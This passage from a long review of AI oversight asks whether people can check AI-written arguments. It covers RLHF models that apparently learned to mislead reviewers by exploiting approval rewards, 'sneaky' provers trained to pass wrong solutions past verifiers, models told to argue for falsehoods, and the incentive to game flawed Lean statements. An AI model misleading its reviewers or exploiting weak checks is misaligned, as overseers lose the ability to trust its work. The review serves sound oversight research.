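Wen and colleagues also trained the models with rewards for correct answers and tested them on 160 of the 250 questions. This time correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and reviewers' false acceptances increased much less than before. The reading model learned to pick right answers but not to argue for them, so reviewers often said they were unsure. This contrast suggested that the original models had learned to exploit weaknesses in the approval-based rewards.

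These results need a strong caveat, because Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code behind them. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, they say the bugs made the training unrealistic and very prone to exploitation. When they corrected the problems for one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. In their post on ICLR Blogposts, they stress that they don't question the general point that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

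The criticism concerns how the models came to be misleading. Reviewers still accepted up to 70% of the wrong outputs, so the study remains evidence about how people judge convincing mistakes. But it is now poor evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such mistakes at this rate. It remains plausible that errors concentrate in reviewers' blind spots, as predicted, but one of the main experiments cited for this no longer supports it well.

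Newer evidence shows that strong models can argue well for false claims when asked to. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a frontier model. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The model could both raise and lower belief, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards.

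More people changed their minds by a large amount when the model argued against the theory than when it argued for it, and later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments. The experiment measured persuasion and did not ask anyone to check an argument, so it doesn't show how often checkers accept a wrong one. But a person who approves an argument because it is persuasive can be misled in the same way.

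### Short tasks, non-experts and older models

None of these percentages apply directly to, say, a senior engineer who reviews an AI agent's work in late 2026. The participants were mostly crowdworkers, freelancers and students, and they spent between one and twenty minutes on each item. Specialists know more and can take longer, although mathematicians who check long AI-written proofs also have difficulties. But the checkers in these studies were sometimes better than typical ones. Wen's team, for example, began with 45 people for the reading task and kept 35, dropping those who scored very badly, particularly those who agreed with the model blindly.

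GPT-3.5, the 2023 version of GPT-4 and the small models in the RLHF study are also far weaker than current systems. It is hard to say whether people would accept wrong arguments more or less often from stronger models. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain are likely to be subtler, and its good record gives people more reason to defer to it. In the 106-person study, GPT-4 was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and people still trusted it too much. A model that is wrong once in a hundred answers would give them less practice at catching errors.

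A reviewer can also reach the right verdict without finding the flaw. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) points out that most oversight experiments record only whether the judge's final verdict was correct. A reviewer who rejects a wrong program because its style looks careless scores the same as one who found the bug, but will fail when a model writes tidier code. The researchers therefore collected flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding, law and Lojban, and experts marked most of the errors. The collection includes arguments that correctly call a program wrong but give the wrong reason. So far the researchers have tested AI models on the collection. Testing people the same way would show how much of people's success comes from checking the argument.

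### Do written critiques help?

A model can also help the checker by pointing out possible flaws. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, using summaries of stories and articles. Some summaries contained a flaw that a person had deliberately made hard to spot. Reviewers who worked alone found the intended flaw 27% of the time. Reviewers who also saw up to eight criticisms written by a model found it 45% of the time, without taking much longer, but they still missed more than half of the flaws.

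Critiques also made people harsher. When the model had written the summary, reviewers found something to criticise in 54% of cases without critiques and 78% with them, and they gave lower ratings when assisted. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of assisted criticisms valid, against 73% of unassisted ones. Because assisted reviewers made more criticisms, the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, and the number of valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96.

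*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested a task closer to professional work. The researchers trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to write comments on code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, then compared CriticGPT's comments with reviews by other contractors, who had a median of five years' Python experience and took about 50 minutes per program. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. The researchers attributed this mostly to the human reviewers writing shorter reviews, though some also lacked knowledge of particular Python libraries.

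CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist and complained about trivia much more often than people did. This is partly inherent in the method, since a critic that makes more claims is more likely both to find the real bug and to raise a false alarm. McAleese and colleagues could adjust how many claims the critic made, but they didn't know which balance would be best for training. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and edited them, they caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false alarms. The contractors contributed mainly by deleting bad comments, which is easier than finding a bug from scratch.

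The size of the false alarm problem depends on how many faults there are to find. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated flawless, mostly on tasks other than code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the answers. The critic was finding real errors that people had missed, but about three in four of its reports didn't lead to a substantially lower rating. Reviewers have to sort through these reports, and a reviewer who trusts the critic too much will reject good work.

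The same bias that makes people accept a model's answer could make them accept its criticism. The inserted bugs are a partial safeguard, because the person rating the critiques knows where the real fault is. CriticGPT learned from those ratings, so during training a convincing comment about an imaginary bug was rated against comments that found the real one. Models trained without the inserted bugs did much worse. This safeguard only works when somebody already knows the flaw, and the bugs contractors insert differ from the ones models make naturally.

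Models may also fail to mention flaws that they can detect. Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at telling good answers from bad ones than at explaining what was wrong, and saw no clear sign that this gap closed as models grew. A reviewer who relies on written critiques misses the flaws that a model detects but doesn't explain.

Neither study tested whether critiques lead to better models. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would improve training, but gave a reason why it might not. Contractors who work alone make somewhat different mistakes, but they may start to make the same ones if they all read critiques from the same critic. Their approvals would then contain fewer errors overall, but the errors would be more systematic.

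## Can models be trained to write arguments that people can check?

Critiques help people check an argument after a model has written it. Researchers have also tried to train models to write arguments that are easier to check, a property they call legibility. Rewarding a model for arguments that win approval isn't enough, because convincing mistakes win approval too.

Prover-verifier games try to solve this by also training the checker, a weaker model called the verifier. The verifier learns to spot bad arguments while a stronger model, the prover, learns to write arguments that the verifier accepts. People take part only after training, to test whether they can also check arguments written for a weak model.

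### Why the order of moves matters

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced prover-verifier games using very small neural networks. The verifier earns a reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover earns a reward whenever the verifier says yes, even wrongly. The prover therefore gains by sending real evidence when the correct answer is yes and by misleading the verifier when it is no, so the verifier has to learn to resist being misled.

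In one task, the networks received a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue squares containing a small plus sign, and the question was whether the plus was blue. The verifier could examine only part of the grid, so it depended on the prover for a location to check. During training, the networks developed a sensible routine that nobody had designed. If there was a blue plus, the prover sent its location, and the verifier looked there and accepted. If there was none, the prover sent the location of the patch that looked most like one, and the verifier rejected it.

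Whether such a routine is reliable depends on whether the prover or the verifier first commits to a strategy, meaning a general rule for sending or reading messages. Anil and colleagues prove that the game goes wrong if the prover commits first and the verifier then adapts.

Suppose half the grids contain a blue plus. If the prover commits to honest locations, the verifier learns to give "yes" a probability of, say, 99% on grids with a blue plus and 1% on the others. If the prover commits to meaningless messages, the verifier can't tell the grids apart and gives "yes" a probability of 50% every time. The prover's penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability of "yes", so its average penalty is 2.3 with honest messages and 0.69 with meaningless ones. A prover that commits first therefore does best by telling the verifier nothing. Anil and colleagues call this "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda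 tactic of putting out so much rubbish that people can't tell what is true.

The game works better if the verifier commits to its rule first. Suppose the rule is to say yes only after finding a blue plus at the location it receives. No message can get a red grid past this rule, so the prover gains most by sending true locations for the blue ones. If the rule were looser, the prover would exploit it and the verifier would lose points. Anil and colleagues prove that if the verifier anticipates the prover's response when choosing its rule, the game reaches a stable outcome exactly when the checking is sound and complete. The verifier must also commit before it sees the question, since otherwise it could commit to the right answer for that question and learn nothing about checking.

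If the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, sound checking is one stable outcome, but so is a verifier that ignores the prover. The experiments used this version of the game because it took much less computation. To test the result, the researchers froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. On the grid task, the frozen verifier still rejected every false claim, and it rejected 99% of them when the researchers searched directly for messages that would fool it. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim.

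*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) showed that the verifier-first result depends on technical restrictions, such as a prover that always sends the same message for the same question. Without these restrictions, a stable outcome may be unsound. The paper recovered the guarantee by allowing several rounds of messages and scoring both players on their worst-case rather than average performance. Worst cases are hard to train on because they first have to be found.

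In another test, GPT-4o-mini judged whether Python programs met their specifications, and was about 11% more accurate after questioning GPT-4o than when working alone. But a later change to the training method made GPT-4o-mini much more accurate on its own, so part of the gain may have come from a poorly trained baseline.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the game to models from the GPT-4 family, using grade-school maths problems. When they trained a model only to get the right answer, its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unreadable. According to OpenAI's *prover verifier games improve legibility*, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones.

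The researchers' goal was a property they call checkability, which has two parts:

- **Completeness.** The helpful prover gives correct solutions, and the verifier accepts them.
- **Soundness.** The verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover from the same model family can produce.

This soundness is weaker than the usual kind, which has to hold whatever the prover says. Kirchner and colleagues chose it because they were asking whether one system can trust another of a given size, design and training. In practice they looked for approximate versions of both properties. Each round of training had three steps:

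1. A fresh verifier, in the main experiment about a thousandth of the prover's size, learned to tell correct from incorrect solutions written by earlier provers.
2. The prover trained against this verifier in two roles, with its instructions stating which one to play. The helpful prover earned its reward for solutions that were correct and convincing, and the "sneaky" prover for solutions that were incorrect and convincing.
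3. The new solutions joined the collection for training the next verifier.

The researchers knew the right answer to every problem, so the helpful prover could not profit from a convincing mistake.

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier would accept, and its errors became subtler. In one late example, flatmates have 1,150 square feet to paint, and a gallon of paint covers 400. The sneaky prover gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounded up to four gallons when three are enough. It then carried the extra $50 through an otherwise sound calculation.

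The researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution and collected 15,983 judgements. The contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds of training. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as those from the model before training. The game had made the model far better at solving problems, but its solutions were only about as easy to check as before.

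### What legibility costs

The helpful prover was also less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives their accuracies as about 60% and 80%, respectively. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

A similar trade-off appears in newer models that were not trained to be legible. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected reasoning from 12 open models on maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They gave much smaller models the opening part of a correct chain of reasoning and recorded whether they could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to write reasoning that was less useful to the small ones, although the correlation was modest (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most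 accurate, at 81%, but ranked eleventh for usefulness. Kimi K2 Thinking ranked third for accuracy, at 70%, and first for usefulness, so a fairly accurate model's reasoning isn't always hard to follow.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overstated the tax by making the prover solve the problem and explain it in the same text. They proposed having one model solve the problem in any way and a second write up the result, much as a mathematician works on scrap paper before writing a proof for others.

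Kim and Lee trained a solver only for correct answers, froze it, and then trained a separate translator to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier. The translator also had a "sneaky" role, in which it argued for wrong answers. They tested the models on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
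| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the system lost almost no accuracy. The comparison probably overstates the method's advantage, because the ordinary game did far worse here than in the OpenAI experiment. Kim and Lee note that their ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may partly explain the ordinary game's worse result.

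They also ran no tests with people. They report that the translations became shorter and better organised, but a tidy explanation may still be hard to check. The solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, and a faithful translator has to write up those answers too. If it makes right and wrong answers look equally neat, readers lose one clue that something is wrong.

### Can a small model stand in for a person?

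Both games used models that are now a few generations old, and school maths is easy for current models. The OpenAI study is still useful evidence that training a model to write solutions a small model can check can also make them easier for people to check. The contractors judged solutions more accurately as the prover learned to satisfy a verifier that had never been trained on human ratings.

But the main study measured how well people judge a cooperative model, the helpful prover, whose wrong solutions were ordinary mistakes, not attempts to deceive. The evidence on deception comes from a pilot in which ten contractors had a minute per solution. Their accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell from round to round. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result, and Kirchner and colleagues describe the pilot as potentially flawed.

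If the decline is real, a simple explanation is that the verifier learns from the latest deceptive solutions in each round, while the contractors get no such training. A human reviewer is like a verifier that commits to its rule before the prover does, except that the reviewer didn't choose the rule to withstand this prover. The soundness guarantee applies to the trained verifier, and a person could accept arguments that the verifier would reject.

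The same pilot study tested provers rewarded only for the verifier's approval, whether or not the answer was right. The verifiers became harder to fool, but people's accuracy did not change significantly. A more robust small verifier therefore doesn't guarantee arguments that are more legible to people.

The school problems were also well within the abilities of the contractors, who mainly lacked time. On harder subjects, a reader may lack the knowledge to check even a clear explanation. Roytburg and colleagues found signs of this when small models judged whether a chain of reasoning was correct. On maths, the small models' warnings were more reliable for authors whose reasoning was more useful to weak readers. On graduate-level science, this relationship disappeared once they controlled for length. A reader who can follow each step of a calculation may still have to take a claim about a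 chemical reaction on trust. Roytburg and colleagues didn't test people, and they caution that the link on maths may not be causal.

They also found that errors deliberately inserted into the reasoning could be much easier to catch than natural ones. Small models scored 0.83 on GPT-OSS-120B's maths with inserted errors and 0.47 on that model's own mistakes, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed errors and false alarms. The natural mistakes came from harder problems, which explains some of the difference. A verifier may likewise do worse on sincere mistakes than its success against sneaky solutions suggests.

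Stronger provers are another problem because Kirchner and colleagues define soundness only against provers from the same family. In their experiments, a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size resisted all later attacks after the first round, while one a thousandth of the size remained vulnerable until the fifth. When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and produced gibberish. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a similar model. Nobody knows where a person falls on this scale, and the gap between people and models changes as models improve.

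Zhang and colleagues tested a deceptive prover with newer models by telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to graduate-level science questions in front of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 6.1% of 198 runs, and in 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that its opponent was a smaller model. Sonnet was following instructions and had not been trained against Haiku, so a trained prover could succeed more often.

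Hammond and Adam-Day warn that training a prover this way partly trains a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, and that the skill might work on people too. In the OpenAI experiment, the same model learned to write both the helpful and the deceptive solutions. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the deceptive solutions to train models that write critiques.

### One prover and a few questions for a human

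Prover-verifier games replace the human with a small model during training, whereas Chen and colleagues keep the human but ask them fewer questions. They offer their protocol as an alternative to debate. Theorists had turned to debate partly because the classic single-prover methods require a complete mathematical description of the calculation, which is impossible when some steps depend on human judgement. Adding a second prover removes that requirement, but debate then assumes that the two models are equally capable and that one of them is truthful. Chen and colleagues need neither assumption because they use a single prover and allow it to be dishonest.

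No such protocol can work for every calculation. For example, if a contract is acceptable only when all 200 of its clauses are, one bad clause changes the verdict, so the verifier has to ask about every clause. Chen and colleagues therefore focus on robust calculations, whose result stays the same when a small share of the human answers change.

Suppose a calculation uses 100,000 human judgements, and its result would survive changes to any 1% of them. The simplest version of the protocol then works like this:

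1. The prover runs the whole calculation and lists every question for a human with its answer. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which prevents it from changing the list later.
2. The prover gives a short cryptographic proof that the calculation, with these answers, leads to the claimed result.
3. The verifier picks 200 questions from the list at random and puts them to a person. If any answer differs from the list, the verifier rejects the claim.

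If at most 1% of the listed answers are false, the result is still correct. If more are false, the chance that all 200 checks miss them is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. With 700 checks, it falls below 0.1%. The number of checks needed depends on the 1% threshold, not the length of the calculation, so a calculation with a million judgements would need no more.

This guarantee assumes that the prover can't break the cryptography. Another version holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power, but it takes many more rounds of messages. A third needs only one question, but the answers must follow a simple algebraic formula, a condition that fits a database better than a person's opinions.

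The protocol still depends heavily on human judgement because it treats the person's answers as the truth. If people are systematically wrong about 5% of the questions, it can certify a wrong result. The questions are chosen at random, so the prover can't steer the person towards their blind spots. But if the prover also wrote the document under review, it may have filled the document with mistakes that people don't notice.

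An honest prover also has to predict the person's answers. If its predictions are wrong 2% of the time, it has less than a 2% chance of passing 200 checks, and a person who makes mistakes that often causes the same problem. A practical version would have to tolerate some mismatches between the predictions and the answers.

Majority voting, which Chen and colleagues suggest to make tasks robust, doesn't solve the contract's problem. If five people judge each of the 200 clauses, changing three of the 1,000 answers can still reverse the verdict. The result then survives changes to only 0.2% of the answers, and the same formula gives about 1,000 questions, as many as there are answers.

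Chen and colleagues report no experiments, and they don't yet know which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough. The verifier also needs a description of the calculation, even if it could never do the calculation itself. Such a description may be available when a company has written rules for approving a document, but not when a model solves a problem that nobody knows how to solve. They leave that case open.

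## What happened when mathematicians had to check AI-written proofs?

In 2026 AI models wrote hundreds of proofs of research-level theorems, and mathematicians had to decide which to believe. This was the largest real trial of proof-or-verify oversight so far, and it took place under fairly favourable conditions. The checkers were specialists who could spend hours or days on a proof, and mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a proof. When somebody points out a real mistake, other specialists can usually confirm it.

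### Ten unpublished lemmas

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and nine colleagues (2026) released ten questions from their own research. They had already proved the answers but never published them, so a model couldn't look them up. That February they gave everyone about a week to try the questions, then released their own proofs.

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced that six solutions had a high chance of being correct, but Scientific American reported that mathematicians had already pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. Within a week, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) listed only five. OpenAI had at first believed its proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after the First Proof team published its commentary and other mathematicians analysed the attempt.

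OpenAI's staff had been paying close attention. For some problems they picked the best of several attempts, and they asked the model to expand parts of some proofs after experts commented. The added detail helps a checker, but choosing among several attempts gives a convincing mistake more chances to get through. Mathematicians corrected this mistake within days, partly because the First Proof team already knew the answers, which nobody does for an open problem.

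Other people sent in proofs too, and Scientific American described the bulk of all the submissions as "a lot of very convincing nonsense".

### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

The organisers didn't grade the February answers. For the second batch, in June, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026, *First Proof Second Batch*) ran four AI systems on ten new problems themselves and recruited 30 specialists to referee the 39 resulting proofs. At least two referees read each proof, without knowing which system had written it, and rated it essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit only for rejection.

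A proof could pass with a mistake in it. If referees were unsure how serious a mistake was, the organisers told them to ask whether a specialist could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to check the fix. If so, the proof needed only minor revisions, which counted as a pass. By this standard, at least one of the four systems produced a passing proof for seven of the ten problems. On a problem in metric geometry, no system made substantial progress.

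Referees repeatedly found that the proofs covered routine steps in meticulous detail but hurried past the hardest ones, sometimes by claiming that a key step followed from "standard arguments" or by citing papers that did not contain the result. Such gaps are hard to catch because the careful routine work takes up the checker's time and inspires trust, while the gap may be a single sentence. This pattern fits the prediction that errors gather where reviewers are least likely to look, but it could also arise because any author who can't finish a proof gets stuck at the hardest steps.

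Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, later turned some of these proofs into a test for AI checkers. Of the 16 proofs in their set, 13 are flawed, but this isn't the error rate of AI-written proofs, because the researchers selected which proofs to include. They dropped one system whose proofs contained many errors, and kept only proofs that every referee had called essentially flawless or that every referee had sent back for major revisions. This excluded proofs that needed only minor revisions and those on which the referees disagreed.

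The set is more useful for measuring how much an AI reviewer misses. The referees had found 24 errors in the 13 flawed proofs. GPT-5.5 found 54% of them when it read the proofs as written, and repeated runs added almost nothing. Barkallah and colleagues then had the model rewrite each proof as a series of short, self-contained steps, each with its assumptions and conclusion, and check the steps separately. With this method it found 66% of the errors, and 71% after repeated runs. On a single run, about a quarter of the errors the model reported matched nothing the referees had found.

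Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that grading an AI-generated solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task". The organisers took this into account in the third batch, in October, by allowing an incorrect proof to score below zero, while a blank submission scored zero. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), this makes the burden of reading a wrong proof part of the test.

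*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists how many of ten problems each system solved correctly. ProofCouncil, built by an academic team, solved nine, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, submitted nothing for five problems, which left the referees fewer proofs to check, although two of its five submissions fell short. The problems and the scoring had both changed since June, so ProofCouncil's score doesn't measure progress since then.

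### 722 manuscripts at once

Unlike First Proof, OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts did not match the number of proofs to the number of referees. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI acknowledged that some proofs without a formal check might contain errors. It had consulted a panel of mathematicians about the release, but the panel did not endorse the findings.

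Liu (2026) estimates in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a version in the formal language Lean.

A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reported that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI revised fourteen others, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reported that the changes fixed problems with proofs, statements, assumptions and citations.

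These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the release. The true share with errors is probably higher, because a few days is very little time to read 722 research papers. In the June exercise, thirty referees spent two days on 39 proofs of at most 12 pages, or about a day and a half of expert time per proof. At that rate, 722 manuscripts would take roughly 1,100 days of expert time. Longer or harder manuscripts would take more, and many of these results have few specialists who could check them.

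### Eleven preprints, eleven mistakes

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent called OSVerify to reduce this burden. They ran it on eleven OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its field. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every preprint, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected.

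Nie and colleagues say that OpenAI's internal models overlooked these mistakes, while Liu says that OpenAI's internal review did. Liu helped build OSVerify, so both accounts come from people with an interest in its success. The eleven papers also weren't a random sample of AI-written mathematics.

Still, the result is awkward for any arrangement in which a person can only accept or reject. Approving one of these papers would have meant accepting a flawed proof of a true theorem, and rejecting it for the mistake would have thrown the theorem away. Mathematicians have time to send a paper back for repairs, but in a safety review, a flawed argument is a poor reason to trust a conclusion, even if the conclusion later turns out to be true.

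In OSVerify, a proposer splits the proof into smaller and smaller parts and lists possible errors in each. A validator then considers one proposed error at a time, with the full proof in view, and decides whether the error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. Judging one proposed error is easier than judging the whole proof. Nie and colleagues tested the same model on both tasks, using research-level problems from First Proof, and measured how well it separated good from bad on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on single proposed errors.

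The aim is to discard wrong proofs before an expert reads them, while losing at most 5% of the correct ones. The table shows how many proofs experts would have to read to find each correct one, if one proof in ten were correct. Nie and colleagues measured the rejection rates on the First Proof problems with a deliberately weak model, gpt-oss-120b.

| Filter before expert review | Wrong proofs rejected | Proofs read per correct one |
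|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10 |
| Vote of 16 AI reviews | 36% | 7.1 |
| OSVerify | 58% | 5.0 |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 62% | 4.6 |

OSVerify halves the amount experts have to read, but roughly four in five of the proofs that reach them are still wrong. The researchers chose the rejection cut-off using the same proofs they tested on, so a filter in real use would probably do somewhat worse. Adding more votes improved the voting method only up to a point, as one would expect if the model keeps missing the same errors.

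One case illustrates the problem of shared blind spots. Liu and two collaborators had an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for over 50 years. Twelve rounds of review by AI models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, found no error in an early draft. OSVerify, running on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found one and suggested fixes.

### What a Lean proof changes

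A formal proof consists of a statement, which sets out the theorem and the definitions it relies on, and a derivation. Lean's checking program, called the kernel, verifies the derivation and rejects any invalid step, however persuasive the surrounding text is. Formal proof therefore comes close to soundness in the strict sense.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much reading formal verification can save. It has roughly 17 million lines of Lean, which would take one person more than twenty years of full-time work to read at ten seconds a line. The hypothesis itself fits in a sentence: apart from the well-understood zeros at the negative even numbers, every zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part ½. Lean's kernel checks the proof steps, so a mathematician who wants to know whether the hypothesis is true only has to check that the Lean statement expresses this sentence, that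 the definitions behind it are right, and that the proof adds no extra assumptions.

Checking in this way doesn't show why the theorem is true. Liu notes that Levent Alpöge released the proof with a short explanatory note instead of a conventional paper. People can accept or reject the claim without understanding the proof, but mathematicians still have to understand the method to use it elsewhere.

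The results that OpenAI published in August show how formal and human checking differ. As described in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people wrote up the model's arguments with its help, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 reviews of the ten results that their own project had collected. They separate three things that a reader might run together:

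- the statement that Lean checked;
- the theorem in the published manuscript;
- the achievement that the company advertised.

Lean guarantees only the statement it checked. A person has to compare that statement with the published theorem and then judge whether the theorem is as new and important as the announcement suggests.

The reviews left no confirmed serious errors in the main results, but reviewers disagreed about the written proof of Ehrhart's volume conjecture, an inequality in geometry. One asked for minor revisions, while another asked for major revisions because some passages were too compressed for anyone to check fully. Lean had already accepted a formal version of the result, so the doubt concerned only the written proof.

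Another review reported an error that didn't exist. The software that extracted the manuscript's text from a PDF had dropped the bar over one symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and the reviewers withdrew it once they looked at the original page.

### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

If the formal statement is wrong, a valid proof establishes the wrong result. The mistake can also make the theorem much easier to prove. For example, someone formalising a theorem might accidentally assume a number that is both positive and negative. No such number exists, so any conclusion follows, and Lean will accept a proof a few lines long. A model rewarded for getting proofs accepted would have an incentive to find statements like this.

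Careful people make such mistakes quite often. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) took 50 papers from a leading mathematics journal and wrote the statement of each main result in Lean by hand, without its proof. The work took ten months. The team, which included experienced Lean users, then reviewed every statement in depth and finally asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to search for remaining mistakes.

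The AI audit found no significant problem with 32 of the 50 papers. In 11 (22%), it found mistakes in the team's formalisation that the human review had missed. In the remaining seven, it found that the published theorem was false as printed because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. For example, one theorem in combinatorics gives an upper bound that contains the logarithm of a certain size. When that size is 1, the logarithm is 0 and the bound fails. A specialist would assume a size of at least 2, but in Lean the assumption must be stated.

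Browning and colleagues fixed the mistakes before releasing the dataset, and nobody has found another since. This suggests that AI critics can also help check whether a statement means what its author intended. The prompt told the critics to test special cases and to look for a suspiciously simple proof or disproof, which is a good way to expose a statement that doesn't.

Less controlled collections need many more corrections. FormalConjectures is a public repository of Lean statements, most of them open problems. By 2 October 2026 it held 3,604 statements, and its contributors had merged 511 fixes for faulty ones, about one for every seven statements. The share of faulty statements could be lower or higher, because one statement may need several fixes and others may contain mistakes nobody has noticed.

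People increasingly focus on writing the statements, while AI systems handle the derivations. Browning and colleagues put their 50 statements on a public leaderboard in mid-August. About six weeks later, AI systems and the people running them had submitted accepted proofs for 40. The conditions weren't controlled, and the papers already contained the proofs in ordinary language. Even so, the entrants took far less time than the team had needed to write the statements.

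Mathematicians can also disagree publicly about what a formal statement means. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, along with about 230,000 lines of Lean. According to Liu, mathematicians disputed whether the formal statement faithfully captured the informal one. Mint had described the proof as a proposed solution to the prize problem, but Liu notes that it concerned a fluid driven by an outside force and so did not settle the unforced version. Lean's kernel could not have settled whether the formal statement was faithful or whether the proof solved the prize problem.

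### Questions without a formal statement

The need for a formal statement is a severe limit even in pure mathematics. Browning and colleagues rated all 207 papers from the same period by how hard their main theorems would be to state in Lean. They placed 74 in the two hardest categories and formalised none of them. They had started with the easiest papers, so some of the 74 may still be formalised later, but in several fields the theorems are often essentially impossible to state until somebody adds the missing definitions to Lean's library. The 11 mistakes therefore came mostly from papers whose theorems were easier to state.

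Outside mathematics, a formal statement usually has to stand in for something vaguer. A company could write a precise condition for a contract or an AI model, and a program could confirm that the condition holds, but a person would still have to decide whether meeting it makes the contract acceptable or the model safe. The team working on the Annals could compare each formal statement with a published theorem and write to the theorem's author when the meaning was unclear. Nobody can check a formal statement of model safety this way, so mistakes in it would probably be more common and harder to detect.

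For most such questions, people have to check an argument written in ordinary language, as the First Proof referees did. The results in mathematics probably make this kind of checking look more reliable than it would be elsewhere, because the referees were experts who shared a standard of correctness. Two lawyers may reasonably disagree about whether a clause is flawed, and further checking won't settle it.

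One wrong step can invalidate a mathematical proof, and the sign error in October invalidated three papers. Many practical arguments, by contrast, rest on several separate pieces of evidence, so the conclusion may survive if one of them fails. This helps only if the pieces are separate, and the twelve AI reviews of the Manin proof show how easily pieces that seem separate can turn out not to be.

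Splitting an argument into smaller parts may carry over beyond mathematics better than formal proof does. Barkallah and colleagues expect their method, which states the assumptions and conclusion of every step, to help in the empirical sciences, though they have tested it only on mathematics. The OSVerify experiments suggest that a reviewer does better with one specific objection than with a whole argument, at least when the reviewer is an AI model and the subject is mathematics. A person judging a debate relies on the same advantage, because a second model supplies the objection.

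## How does debate reduce what the human has to judge?

Debate gives a second model the job of finding the flaw, so the human only has to settle the point on which the two models end up disagreeing. Irving and colleagues set it out as a game between two models, which they call Alice and Bob:

1. Both models receive a question.
2. Each gives an answer, and the answers may be the same.
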